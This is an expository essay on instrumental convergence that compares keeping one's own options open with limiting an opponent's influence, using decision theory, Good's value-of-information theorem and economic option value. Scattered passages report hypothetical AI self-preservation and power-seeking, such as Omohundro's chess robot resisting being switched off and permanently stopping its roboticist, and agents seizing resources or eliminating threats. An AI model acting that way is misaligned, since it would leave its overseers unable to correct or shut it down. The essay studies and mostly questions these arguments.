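# Instrumental reasons to keep options open and to limit the effect of others' choices

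## Agents, goals and whose choices decide the outcome

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims tend to want some of the same things along the way. Most writing about it concerns artificial intelligence, because the claim might help predict what systems will do when nobody knows their aims. But it also applies to people, since money, time and good health help with almost any plan a person might have. Two of the supposed shared aims are keeping one's own options open and stopping other agents from changing the outcome. Both look like ways of staying in control, but the first leaves the outcome dependent on a later decision, while the second removes a decision that could have affected it.

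### Goals, utilities and decision trees

An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help it achieve a final goal. If a student wants to master the Italian subjunctive so that she can read Dante in Italian, reading Dante is her final goal and mastering the subjunctive is an instrumental goal.

Decision theorists represent an agent's final goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when it might rain. The walker dislikes carrying an umbrella in the sun but dislikes getting wet more. Suppose that staying dry without the umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry with it 5, and getting wet 0,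 and that the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker does better to take it. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but leaving the umbrella gives 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so the walker does better to leave it.

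A decision tree lays out the stages of a decision. It has choice nodes, where the agent selects a branch; chance nodes, where each branch has some probability; and outcomes at the tips. Suppose the walker can wait at the door to see whether it rains, so that the chance node comes before the choice node. She takes the umbrella if it rains (5) and leaves it if it's sunny (10), for an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7, minus any loss from waiting. A strategy is a plan that covers every choice node, and each strategy produces a lottery, which is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney (2025) sets up the problem this way in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* An agent that maximises expected utility values each branch by the best lottery it could still get from there. This is an assumption about how the agent reasons, and it is compatible with any final goals.

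### From drives to a thesis about most goals

The modern form of the argument starts with *The Basic AI Drives*, in which Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He argued that such systems will try to improve themselves, protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, Omohundro (2009) illustrated the point with a chess robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so its goal of winning games gives it a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving.

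Omohundro argued in the talk that such a system should maximise expected utility because agents who don't are open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles without ever ending up better off by her own standards, and others can take money from her as she goes. He thought a system able to rewrite itself would have reason to remove faults of this kind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less convinced, observing in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent who never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and may save effort. Tarsney also doubts arguments that optimisation turns every agent into an expected-utility maximiser, but adopts the assumption because it is standard in the field.

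Bostrom's paper named the idea that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because those things make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. He disliked the word "drive" because most people file a tax return without having a drive to do so. They file because it serves nearly all their other aims.

Bostrom named five such instrumental goals. Self-preservation is useful because an agent that still exists later can still act for its goal. Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unaltered, since an agent whose goals have changed will no longer work for its present ones. Cognitive enhancement improves decisions, technological perfection gets more out of the same inputs, and resource acquisition supplies the matter and energy that almost any project uses. Bostrom qualified these claims a good deal. An agent with reliable expert advice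 may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its competitors have secured the accessible resources may have nothing to gain by expanding. But he thought that even an agent with a very modest goal could have a use for more resources. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about by doing so.

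Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* restated the thesis almost word for word and added a much more serious conclusion, that one can begin to see an argument for fearing existential catastrophe as the default result of creating machine superintelligence. Gallow says in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom never formulated this argument carefully and that he flagged most of its steps as speculative.

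Bostrom also did not say how many goals make "a wide range". Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online guide to the theory of AI alignment (the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend), offers a test. It considers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple language, that work as utility functions and that an agent could feasibly optimise. A kind of plan passes if the best available plan would be of that kind for at least 90 per cent of them. The entry calls the 90 per cent threshold arbitrary, and whether a plan meets it is judged by intuition, without running the programs. Even a kind of plan that passes is only a default, and some goals are exceptions. An agent that wants to make paperclips *without using any superconductors* will not build superconducting cables, however useful they are to other agents.

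Gallow's threshold is much lower. He counts an act as convergent, in a weak sense, if an agent with *n* acts to choose from has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it, given that we know almost nothing about the agent's desires. With ten acts, a chance of 11 per cent is enough. Two writers could therefore agree on the probability of every act and still disagree on whether instrumental convergence is true.

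### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow's more important point is that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power, technology or resources would be valuable for an agent to have with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build a better brain first, because that would delay the milk.

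Arbital, though far more favorable to the thesis, also warns that showing a plan beats doing nothing proves very little. The plan has to beat the alternatives for most goals. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, but so would buying a $400 ticket from someone else.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would face much smaller drawbacks than we do and so would be readier to accept them. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. This seems right about drawbacks like finding the work disagreeable. It is less convincing about time and materials, since an abler agent needs less of both to earn the same money, whatever it wants, though it also has better uses for an hour. So greater ability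 doesn't remove the billionaire problem, and we have to settle it for the particular decision the agent faces. To predict what agents will do, we need the second claim, the one about pursuit. From here on, saying that agents "tend to" do something means that they would choose to do it given the available alternatives.

### Two claims about control

The first of the two claims is that agents with many different final goals act to keep more outcomes open to their own later choice. Option preservation is not one of Bostrom's five convergent instrumental goals, but Tarsney lists keeping one's options open among the goals that writers have proposed as convergent. Staying alive is a clear case of option preservation, since a dead agent has no options.

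The second claim is that agents with many different final goals seek independence from others' choices when they face an opponent. Independence here means that what others choose makes little difference to the outcome, and an opponent is an agent whose preferences over the outcomes at stake are opposed to their own. Early statements of this claim appear in the same papers as the rest of the thesis. Omohundro (2013) wrote in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the chess robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it will have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. He added that systems will prefer to take resources early, partly because that keeps others from using them. Bostrom concluded that an agent with the goal of calculating the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals.

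Comparing the claims requires a notion of sensitivity to a choice, which is how much the probabilities of the outcomes change when one party chooses differently and all else stays fixed. Suppose a diner has narrowed the evening down to two restaurants. She may pick between them herself at seven o'clock, let her brother pick, or go wherever there is a free table. At six o'clock both restaurants are still possible in all three cases, but her dinner is sensitive to her own later choice in the first, to her brother's choice in the second, and to chance in the third.

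The claim that "agents reduce the sensitivity of the future to decisions" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose decisions. Preserving options keeps the future sensitive to the agent's own later decisions, while making the outcome independent of an opponent reduces its sensitivity to the opponent's decisions. Omohundro's robot does both when it stops the roboticist, because it keeps its own future moves and cancels the roboticist's. We can't say whether the future then depends more or less on decisions in total without first specifying how to add the two sensitivities.

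An outcome can be sensitive to an agent's choice and still be predictable. If the diner always picks the Thai restaurant when it is on offer, anyone who knows her can predict at six where she will eat. Her dinner is still fully sensitive to her choice, because she would eat elsewhere if she chose otherwise. An agent with fixed goals and every option open can make the future easy to predict and impossible for anyone else to alter.

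The claims about keeping options open and limiting the effect of others' choices do not cover chance. Gallow finds that agents with random desires lean towards acts that leave less to chance, but that result needs separate assumptions.

### One move and three ways to settle it

A small example quantifies the difference. An agent can take outcome 1 now, or it can move to a place where either outcome 2 or outcome 3 will happen. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we model its utilities for the three outcomes as independent draws from one continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. This is a simple case of a random utility function, which favours no outcome in advance. Ties have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst. How likely is the agent to prefer moving?

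Suppose first that the agent itself will pick between 2 and 3. It will get the better of them, so it prefers to move unless outcome 1 is the best of all three. Outcome 1 is best with probability 1/3, so the agent prefers to move with probability 2/3. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gets the same ratio by counting. In its version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once to a ghost, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death gets the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

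If an opponent who wants the worst for the agent picks instead, the agent will get the worse of outcomes 2 and 3. It therefore gains by moving only if outcome 1 is the worst of the three, which has probability 1/3.

If a coin will pick between the other two outcomes, the agent compares outcome 1 with their average. It stays if outcome 1 is the best of the three and moves if outcome 1 is the worst. If outcome 1 is in the middle, the agent moves when outcome 1 is closer to the worst than to the best, which happens half the time because the distribution is symmetric. The agent therefore moves with probability 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Gallow proves a general result of this kind for one-off decisions. Only the coin's probability depends on the symmetry. If the values are drawn instead from an exponential distribution, where most outcomes have low value and a few have very high value, the agent prefers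 the coin with probability 5/9, and the other two probabilities don't change.

| Outcome 1 is | Probability | Agent will pick | Coin will pick | Opponent will pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the best | 1/3 | stay | stay | stay |
| in the middle | 1/3 | move | move half the time | stay |
| the worst | 1/3 | move | move | move |
| Probability of preferring to move | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Who makes the later choice affects the agent's decision only in the middle row, where outcome 1 is neither best nor worst for the agent. It moves if it will pick between the other two outcomes itself, and stays if its opponent will. Moving makes the outcome depend on that later choice, while staying prevents the choice from mattering. The agent's utilities and the two outcomes available after moving are the same in both cases.

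Adding outcomes to the second place widens the gaps between the figures. With nine outcomes there instead of two, the same reasoning gives 9/10 if the agent will pick among them, 1/2 if the pick is a fair random draw, and 1/10 if the opponent will pick. The 9/10 figure just reaches Arbital's threshold. The number of outcomes that remain possible is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to what the agent will do.

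The agent may also be unsure who will get to pick. If the agent picks with probability *q* and the opponent picks otherwise, and the utilities are drawn uniformly from some range, then the agent prefers to move with probability (1 + *q*)/3. This is greater than one half only when *q* is greater than one half.

The low figure of 1/3 depends on the other party being a true opponent. A friend who ranks the outcomes as the agent does would choose what the agent would have chosen, and the probability of moving returns to 2/3. A stranger whose preferences are unknown and unrelated to the agent's is no worse for the agent than the coin.

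## Why an agent keeps its options open

Suppose an agent can either take one outcome now or move and then choose between two others. If its goals are unknown, it prefers to move with probability 2/3, assuming it will later pick the better of the two. The argument that more options can't hurt rests on the same assumption. Philosophers and economists worked out several versions of that argument long before anyone applied it to AI.

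### A larger set contains the smaller one

Suppose a walker can take the coast path or the valley path, and then someone opens a third path over the hill. She can still take either of the old paths, so the best path open to her is at least as good as before. In general, if every act in a set A is also in a larger set B, then

best expected utility in B ≥ best expected utility in A,

because the best act in A is also in B. If the hill path beats the other two, the walker gains. If it doesn't, she ignores it.

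The inequality is trivial, but inferring from it that an agent is never worse off with more options requires three premises. The old acts must still be available and lead to the same outcomes as before. The agent must later choose what is best by its present goals. And having the extra acts must not involve fees, lost time or adverse reactions from other people.

Even then, the conclusion is only that the agent does at least as well with the ability as without it. Gallow points out that this is true by definition of any ability that has no drawbacks, and that it is equally true of birthday candles if they have no drawbacks, though nobody expects a superintelligent agent to hoard them.

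Also, in many real choices, neither set of options contains the other. The agent that moves gives up outcome 1 to choose between outcomes 2 and 3, so the inequality doesn't establish which place is better. Keeping money comes closer to preserving every option. Someone with $20,000 in the bank can buy a car next month or buy something else, but she goes without the car this month.

### Free information

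In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a similar result about evidence. If an agent maximises expected utility and can look at some evidence for free before choosing, it never expects to do worse by looking. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence when one based on less is just as correct relative to that evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces Good's answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

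Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem in *Don't Look Now* with a racehorse, Red Rum. You can bet a dollar on him at even odds or not bet, and you can listen to a tipster first for free. Suppose the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss, and Red Rum's chance of winning is 70 per cent if the forecast is a win and 30 per cent if it is a loss. Without the tip, his chance is 50 per cent, so betting and not betting both have an expected value of zero. With the tip, you bet only when the forecast is a win. You then expect to make 70 − 30 = 40 cents, and the tipster forecasts a win half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents.

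The proof is short. Write P(k) for the probability that the evidence turns out to be k, and EU(a | k) for the expected utility of act a given k. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each k, and expects

Σ P(k) × max EU(a | k).

An agent that doesn't look has to use one act throughout, and expects

max Σ P(k) × EU(a | k).

Looking gives at least as much as not looking, because the act picked for each k is at least as good for that k as the single act picked for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent that looks to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. Such a government can't do worse than one that must set a single regime for the whole country, since it could set the same regime everywhere.

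So Good's theorem is the walker's argument applied to plans. The plans that can vary with the evidence include those that ignore it. As the statistician Leonard Savage had written in 1954, "the person is free to ignore the observation." The gain is zero if the same act is best whatever the evidence is. If Red Rum's chance were 60 per cent after one forecast and 55 per cent after the other, you would bet either way, and the tip would be worth nothing.

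Philosophers have found exceptions, most of which violate one of the premises about options. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the novel's villain is. Knowing would spoil the suspense and lead her to read the biography instead, so she does better not to find out. Once she knows who the villain is, she no longer has the option of reading the novel in suspense.

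Ahmed and Salow's own exception is an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can judge its position only to within one step, so if it points to 53, you learn only that it points to 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. So whenever the position is odd, you will think it is probably even, and vice versa. Suppose someone sells bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins. If you don't look, you will buy neither. If you do, you will always buy the losing one, and you can foresee this before looking. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example relies on a contested view of what people learn from inexact perception.

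In *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, Wheeler retells a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which free information hurts the player who receives it because of how the other player reacts. Neither player knows which of two states they are in. Player 2 has a safe act and two specialised acts, one suited to each state. Without knowing the state, she plays safe, and each player gets 2. If she learns the state, and player 1 knows that she has, he expects her to play the act suited to it, which could leave him with nothing. He protects himself, and she gets at most 1.5. This exception is the most important one, because situations in which others can see what an agent knows and respond to it are much more common than unmarked clocks.

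The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not extend to agents with imprecise ones, such as someone who will only say that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent.

### What an option is worth

Economists came to see the value of keeping options open by studying public works that can't be undone, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners often replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they don't mind risk.

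Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model he and Arrow used. A planner can develop a plot of land now, or leave it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent, and before the second period she learns what each use of the land is worth. Suppose developing the plot is worth 10, whether she does it now or later, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 18 or 4, with equal chance.

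| | Preserving proves worth 18 | Preserving proves worth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Commit now to preserving | 18 | 4 | 11 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 18 | 10 | 14 |

If the planner has to commit now, her best choice is to preserve the plot, for an average of 11. If she waits, she will preserve it if that turns out to be worth 18 and develop it if preserving is worth only 4, for an average of 14. The option to decide later is therefore worth 3. If she must renew a building permit to keep that option, it is worth paying up to 3. If the permit costs 4, she should let it lapse and preserve the plot.

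In Fisher's general formula, the option's value is the expected value of the best use minus the highest expected value of any single use. This difference can't be negative, for the same reason that Good's tipster can't do harm.

The gain of 3 comes entirely from learning. If the planner will know no more next year than she does now, she will preserve the plot then for the same average of 11, and waiting gains her nothing. The OECD therefore treats the chance to learn more as a condition for this kind of option to have value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. What she learns must also be able to change her decision. If developing were worth 20, she would develop whatever she learned, and if it were worth 3, she would never develop. The option is worth the most, 3.5, when developing is worth 11, the average value of preserving.

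An option can be valuable in this sense and still not be worth keeping. Suppose developing this year would bring in an extra 5 in rent, which the planner loses if she waits. Developing now is worth 15 and waiting is worth 14, so she should develop. But if she waited, learning would still improve her result from 11 to 14.

Fisher argued that his measure of option value was equivalent to the one that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck used for business investment. Their measure is the best an investor can do if she can act now or later, minus the best she can do if she must act now or never. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that Fisher was mistaken, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the measures differ. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning if the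 planner waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's is what she gains from being allowed to wait. Both equal 3 in the original example. With the rent included, Arrow and Fisher's is still 3 but Dixit and Pindyck's is zero. These figures illustrate Gallow's distinction between what is valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue.

People seem to behave roughly as Henry's result predicts. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) found strong laboratory support for the prediction that someone who expects more information before later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The theory is well supported for all-or-nothing choices like the planner's. When the choice is how much to develop, and benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount developed, the effect holds only under further conditions.

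### Whose uncertainty is it?

The planner knows what she wants but is unsure about the plot. People can also be unsure what they will want. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied how people rank sets of options from which they will later choose one. He defined a preference for flexibility as ranking every set at least as high as each of its subsets. Someone with this preference may rank two sets combined strictly above either one alone.

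Suppose a diner is equally likely to want Thai or Italian food this evening. Either restaurant is worth 6 to her if she is in the mood for it and 2 if she isn't. Booking one now is worth 4 on average, while keeping both options is worth 6 because she can choose once she knows what she wants. If she already knew she would want Thai, having both options would be worth no more than the Thai restaurant alone. So if she would pay to keep both, economists infer that she is unsure of her future tastes. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who would rather the restaurant didn't serve dessert.

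For both the planner and the diner, the option has value because the agent doesn't yet know how it will choose. The agent with unknown goals does know its own utilities, but we don't. Suppose they are 5 for outcome 1, 9 for outcome 2 and 1 for outcome 3. It moves because it wants outcome 2. If we took outcome 3 away, it would still move, and getting outcome 3 back would be worth nothing to it. But the probability we assign to its moving would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, because only outcomes 1 and 2 would be left and, given what we know, each is equally likely to be the better one. In Tarsney's model too, the randomness in the utility function represents the observer's ignorance.

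Agents can therefore tend to go where there are more options even if none of them cares about having options. Suppose we know only that a traveller is going to one of ten towns, and that nine of them are on the southern line. We should think there is a 90 per cent chance that she will board the southbound train. If she does, it will be because her destination is on that line, not because she wants to keep her options open.

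We can tell the two explanations apart by what the traveller would pay for. If she hasn't decided where to go, she may pay extra for a ticket that is valid to all nine towns. If she is going to Brighton and is sure she'll get there, she won't pay extra, and she won't mind if the railway closes the other eight stations. Our ignorance of her destination supports a prediction about which train she takes, but it gives us no reason to expect her to defend options she doesn't plan to use. The same limit applies to arguments based on counting how many possible goals favour each action, unless the agent is also uncertain about something that matters to it.

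Ahn and Sarver study how an agent's uncertainty about her tastes relates to her later choices, which look random to an observer. They compare the set of options she picks in advance with what she later chooses from it. They identify the conditions under which she correctly anticipates those choices, and those under which she completely overlooks some of the tastes she will have. An agent who overlooks a taste has no reason to keep an option open for it, even if an observer can plainly see that her choices vary.

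An agent that is certain about both its goal and the world gains nothing from options it will not use. Few agents are that certain, since even an agent with a fixed goal can be unsure how best to achieve it. But options lose value as foresight improves. Suppose the planner gets a forecast that is right nine times in ten before she has to decide whether to wait. After a forecast of 18, preserving at once is worth 16.6 and waiting is worth 17.2. After a forecast of 4, developing at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10.8. The forecast reduces the average value of the option to wait from 3 to 0.7. A more capable agent may therefore have less reason than we do to keep a given option open, although it may also take on larger projects in which more can go wrong.

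### What options cost

Gallow notes that a larger menu takes longer to think about, and that it isn't irrational to want to choose from a curated list. Suppose the values of the options are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that examining each option subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff. The best of *n* options has an average value of *n*/(*n* + 1). A tenth option raises that average by 1/110, or about 0.009, which is less than the 0.01 lost by examining it, so the agent should stop at nine. If examining an option subtracted only 0.0001, the agent should examine 99.

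An agent offered a thousand options could examine nine and ignore the rest, so the effort of examining options doesn't by itself make a larger menu worse, though the extra options may add nothing. But the agent can lose if the larger menu replaces a good selection. Nine dishes chosen by a knowledgeable friend are likely to be better than nine picked at random from the full menu.

Gallow observes that having more options than others can breed resentment and competition, which damage an agent's relationships. Making it easier for the agent to think through its options does not reduce this harm, because the others are responding to the options themselves, as player 1 responded to what player 2 knew. An agent can sometimes do better by committing itself, giving up options so that others can rely on what it will do.

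Keeping an option open can also take time, which matters for some goals. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants to bring you milk as soon as possible. Suppose one road reaches a single shop in 10 minutes, and another takes 14 minutes to reach two shops, at least one of which is sure to have milk. If the single shop has run out, the agent needs another 30 minutes to find milk elsewhere. To minimise the expected wait, it should take the road with two shops only if the chance that the single shop has run out is above 4/30, or about 13 per cent. If it knows that the single shop has milk, taking the other road just makes you wait four minutes longer.

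An agent has to use up its options to achieve anything. If the planner renews her permit every year and never decides, the plot stays preserved by default, and she gets an average of 11 minus the cost of the permits. She gets 14 only by acting on what she learns. Similarly, Bernanke (1980) says in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Once the planner knows what the plot is worth, waiting gives her no new information and only makes her worse off. If she then builds on the plot, her later choices can no longer affect whether it is preserved.

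## What agents with random desires tend to choose

If we know nothing about an agent's goals, the probability that it will pass up one outcome to choose between two others is 2/3, or only 1/2 if a coin flip decides between those two. Gallow examined how far results like these extend to other decisions and found that agents with random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, allow them more choices later, or preserve their current desires. He found no general tendency to favour survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, which are the other items on Bostrom's list.

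### Which desires count as random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a random utility function over worlds, where a world is a way everything might turn out, for all the agent knows. He imposes three main conditions on these utilities. First, they all have the same mean, μ, so we don't expect the agent to like any world more than any other. Second, each is symmetric about μ, so a world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, they are independent, so learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives us no information about how much it likes the rest.

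Gallow chose these conditions to fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal. He reasons that if intelligence doesn't make some desires likelier than others, we should treat desires that nobody designed as a random draw from all possible desires. He acknowledges that training an agent for a task might make it likelier to want to do that task, but sets this aside.

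The results also depend on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose a diner can walk to the Thai restaurant or take a taxi. If the worlds record only what she eats, both acts can lead to the same world, and Gallow calls this a small-world decision. If the worlds also record how she got there, she can prefer walking for its own sake. No world can then result from more than one act, which makes this a grand-world decision.

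Gallow thinks we should use grand worlds to predict what real agents will do, because real agents can care about their actions as well as the outcomes. For example, an agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might be able to stop and use humanity's atoms for something else, but a small-world model could leave out the possibility that it would rather not be interrupted. Similarly, Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

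Allowing for such desires doesn't necessarily remove every tendency. Tarsney suggests that if we really don't know what an agent wants, we should think it as likely to be attracted to seeking power for its own sake as to be averse to it. The two possibilities might then cancel out. But we could no longer be certain that the agent would perform any particular act, since it might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to that act.

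### One-off decisions

Gallow's first two propositions concern only which desires are possible. Proposition 1 is that if acts A and B differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act over the other. Because the acts differ, A makes some set of worlds more probable than B does. An agent that gives those worlds a utility of 1 and all others 0 will prefer A, and an agent that does the reverse will prefer B. Infinitely many other pairs of utilities would produce the same preferences.

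According to proposition 2, every act in a grand-world decision is the best one for infinitely many desires. For example, act A is best for an agent that assigns a utility of 1 to every world in which it does A and 0 to every other world. This construction doesn't work in small worlds. Suppose that for each world there is an act that is sure to bring it about, and that there is also one uncertain act that might bring about any of them. An agent that likes some worlds more than others should choose an act that is sure to bring about a world it likes best. The uncertain act can be better than some of the sure ones, but never better than all of them. In the grand-world version, an agent might choose the uncertain act because it would rather not know what is coming.

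Both propositions show that no act is best for every goal, but this doesn't count against instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid using probabilities over goals by considering each goal separately. It argues that any agent that wants something it hasn't yet achieved has a reason to avoid states, such as being shut down, that put its goal out of reach. That may be right for a great many goals, but an agent that wants to be shut down has a reason to seek shutdown.

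Proposition 3 brings in the probabilities. If an agent's desires are random, it is as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A, whatever the two acts are. To prove this, write the difference between their expected utilities as

Σ (P(W | A) − P(W | B)) × U(W),

where U(W) is the utility of world W and P(W | A) is its probability if the agent does A. Now reflect the agent's desires about the mean, so that a world with utility μ + 3 gets μ − 3 instead, and so on for every world. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals, because the utilities are symmetric and independent. They also reverse the sign of the difference. So for every way of preferring A there is an equally likely way of preferring B. Gallow's own proof is more technical, but it uses the same symmetry. The result holds in small worlds too. It can fail without symmetry, as it did in the example with exponential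 utilities.

In a one-off decision, the probability that an agent with random desires chooses a given act is at most 1/2. The agent chooses an act only if it is better than every alternative, and the probability that it is better than any particular alternative is only 1/2.

When there are three or more acts, though, some can be likelier choices than others. For proposition 4, Gallow assumes that the utilities of the worlds all follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. When an act could lead to many worlds, the good ones and the bad ones tend to cancel, and its expected utility stays close to μ. More exactly, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is proportional to

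√(Σ P(W | A)²),

the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. This is 1 for a sure outcome and √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, for a fair coin. Gallow says that acts with a higher figure leave less to chance, and proposition 4 states that, in grand worlds, they are likelier to be the agent's choice.

The effect is fairly small when there are only three acts. Suppose that two of them have sure outcomes, and vary what the third leads to:

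| The third act leads to | Spread | Probability that it is the best |
|---|---|---|
| one sure outcome | 1 | 33.3% |
| one of two outcomes, with chances of 90% and 10% | 0.91 | 32.4% |
| one of two outcomes, with equal chances | 0.71 | 30.4% |
| one of six outcomes, with equal chances | 0.41 | 27.3% |

In Gallow's example, the agent chooses among three acts that leave different amounts to chance. The probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance is about 38 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the middle act and 29 per cent for the act that leaves most to chance.

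An act with a wide spread is more likely to be the best of the three, but also more likely to be the worst. Gallow is right that widening an act's spread makes it more likely to be the best of three or more acts, but his proof is flawed. He argues that a wider spread improves the act's chance of beating its rivals however good the act turns out to be. But if the act turns out worse than average, a wider spread makes it worse still and lowers that chance. His argument would also imply that a wider spread helps in a choice between two acts, where the odds are always even. With three or more acts, an act that turns out worse than average was unlikely to beat all its rivals anyway, so widening its spread lowers its chance less in the bad cases than it raises it in the good ones. With only one rival, the two effects cancel exactly.

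A bigger difficulty is that how much an act leaves to chance depends on how we divide up the worlds. Suppose an act is sure to get the agent a cup of tea. If we count that outcome as a single world, the spread is 1. If we distinguish 100 equally likely arrangements of the leaves at the bottom of the cup, the spread is 0.1, though the act is the same. The spread shrinks because we assumed that the utilities of all worlds are independent, which means the agent typically cares as much about the difference between two arrangements of tea leaves as about the difference between tea and coffee. Splitting the outcomes of every act in the same way wouldn't affect the comparison between acts, but a natural description of the world may not do that.

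Gallow doubts that this bias lends any support to Bostrom's list. An agent can't easily foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so enhancing its own intelligence seems to leave more to chance. If it is a new and disruptive kind of agent, its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask him to pick a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but he is very unlikely to pick either.

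By Proposition 5, an agent with random desires who faces a grand-world decision with *n* acts chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. An act beats each rival with probability 1/2, and beating one rival is evidence that the act is good, which can only raise its chance of beating the next. The probability that it beats all *n* − 1 rivals is therefore at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This lower limit is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. Since the ceiling is 1/2, each of three acts has a probability between 25 and 50 per cent. With ten acts, the lower limit is only about 0.2 per cent, so we can rule out very little.

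### Plans and later choices

Philosophers disagree about how an agent that faces a series of decisions should take account of what it will do later. On the orthodox view, a rational agent is *sophisticated*, meaning it predicts its later choices and takes them as given when it decides what to do now. On the rival view, a rational agent is *resolute*, meaning it picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if departing from the plan would later have a higher expected utility.

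Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens sing and then sail on. He foresaw that he would steer for the rocks once he heard them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. A resolute agent would have carried out the plan without being tied. Gallow points out that an agent able to bind itself like this will behave like a resolute agent. The two behave differently in some unusual cases, such as one in which an agent would pay not to find out what someone has predicted about it. But if an agent maximises expected utility, its desires are stable and nobody's predictions about it matter, then the plan that is best at the start stays best at every later stage, so both kinds of agent act the same way.

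In Gallow's main example, a game called Take or Wait, an agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, that we are equally uncertain about how much the agent wants each, and that it must take *e* if it gets that far. A resolute agent chooses among five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and only one takes *a*, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5. A sophisticated agent knows that if it waits, it will go on to take its favorite of the other four prizes, so it compares *a* with that one. It prefers *a* only if *a* is the best of the five, so it also waits with probability 4/5. Gallow warns that the effect may differ in size between the two kinds of agent in other decisions.

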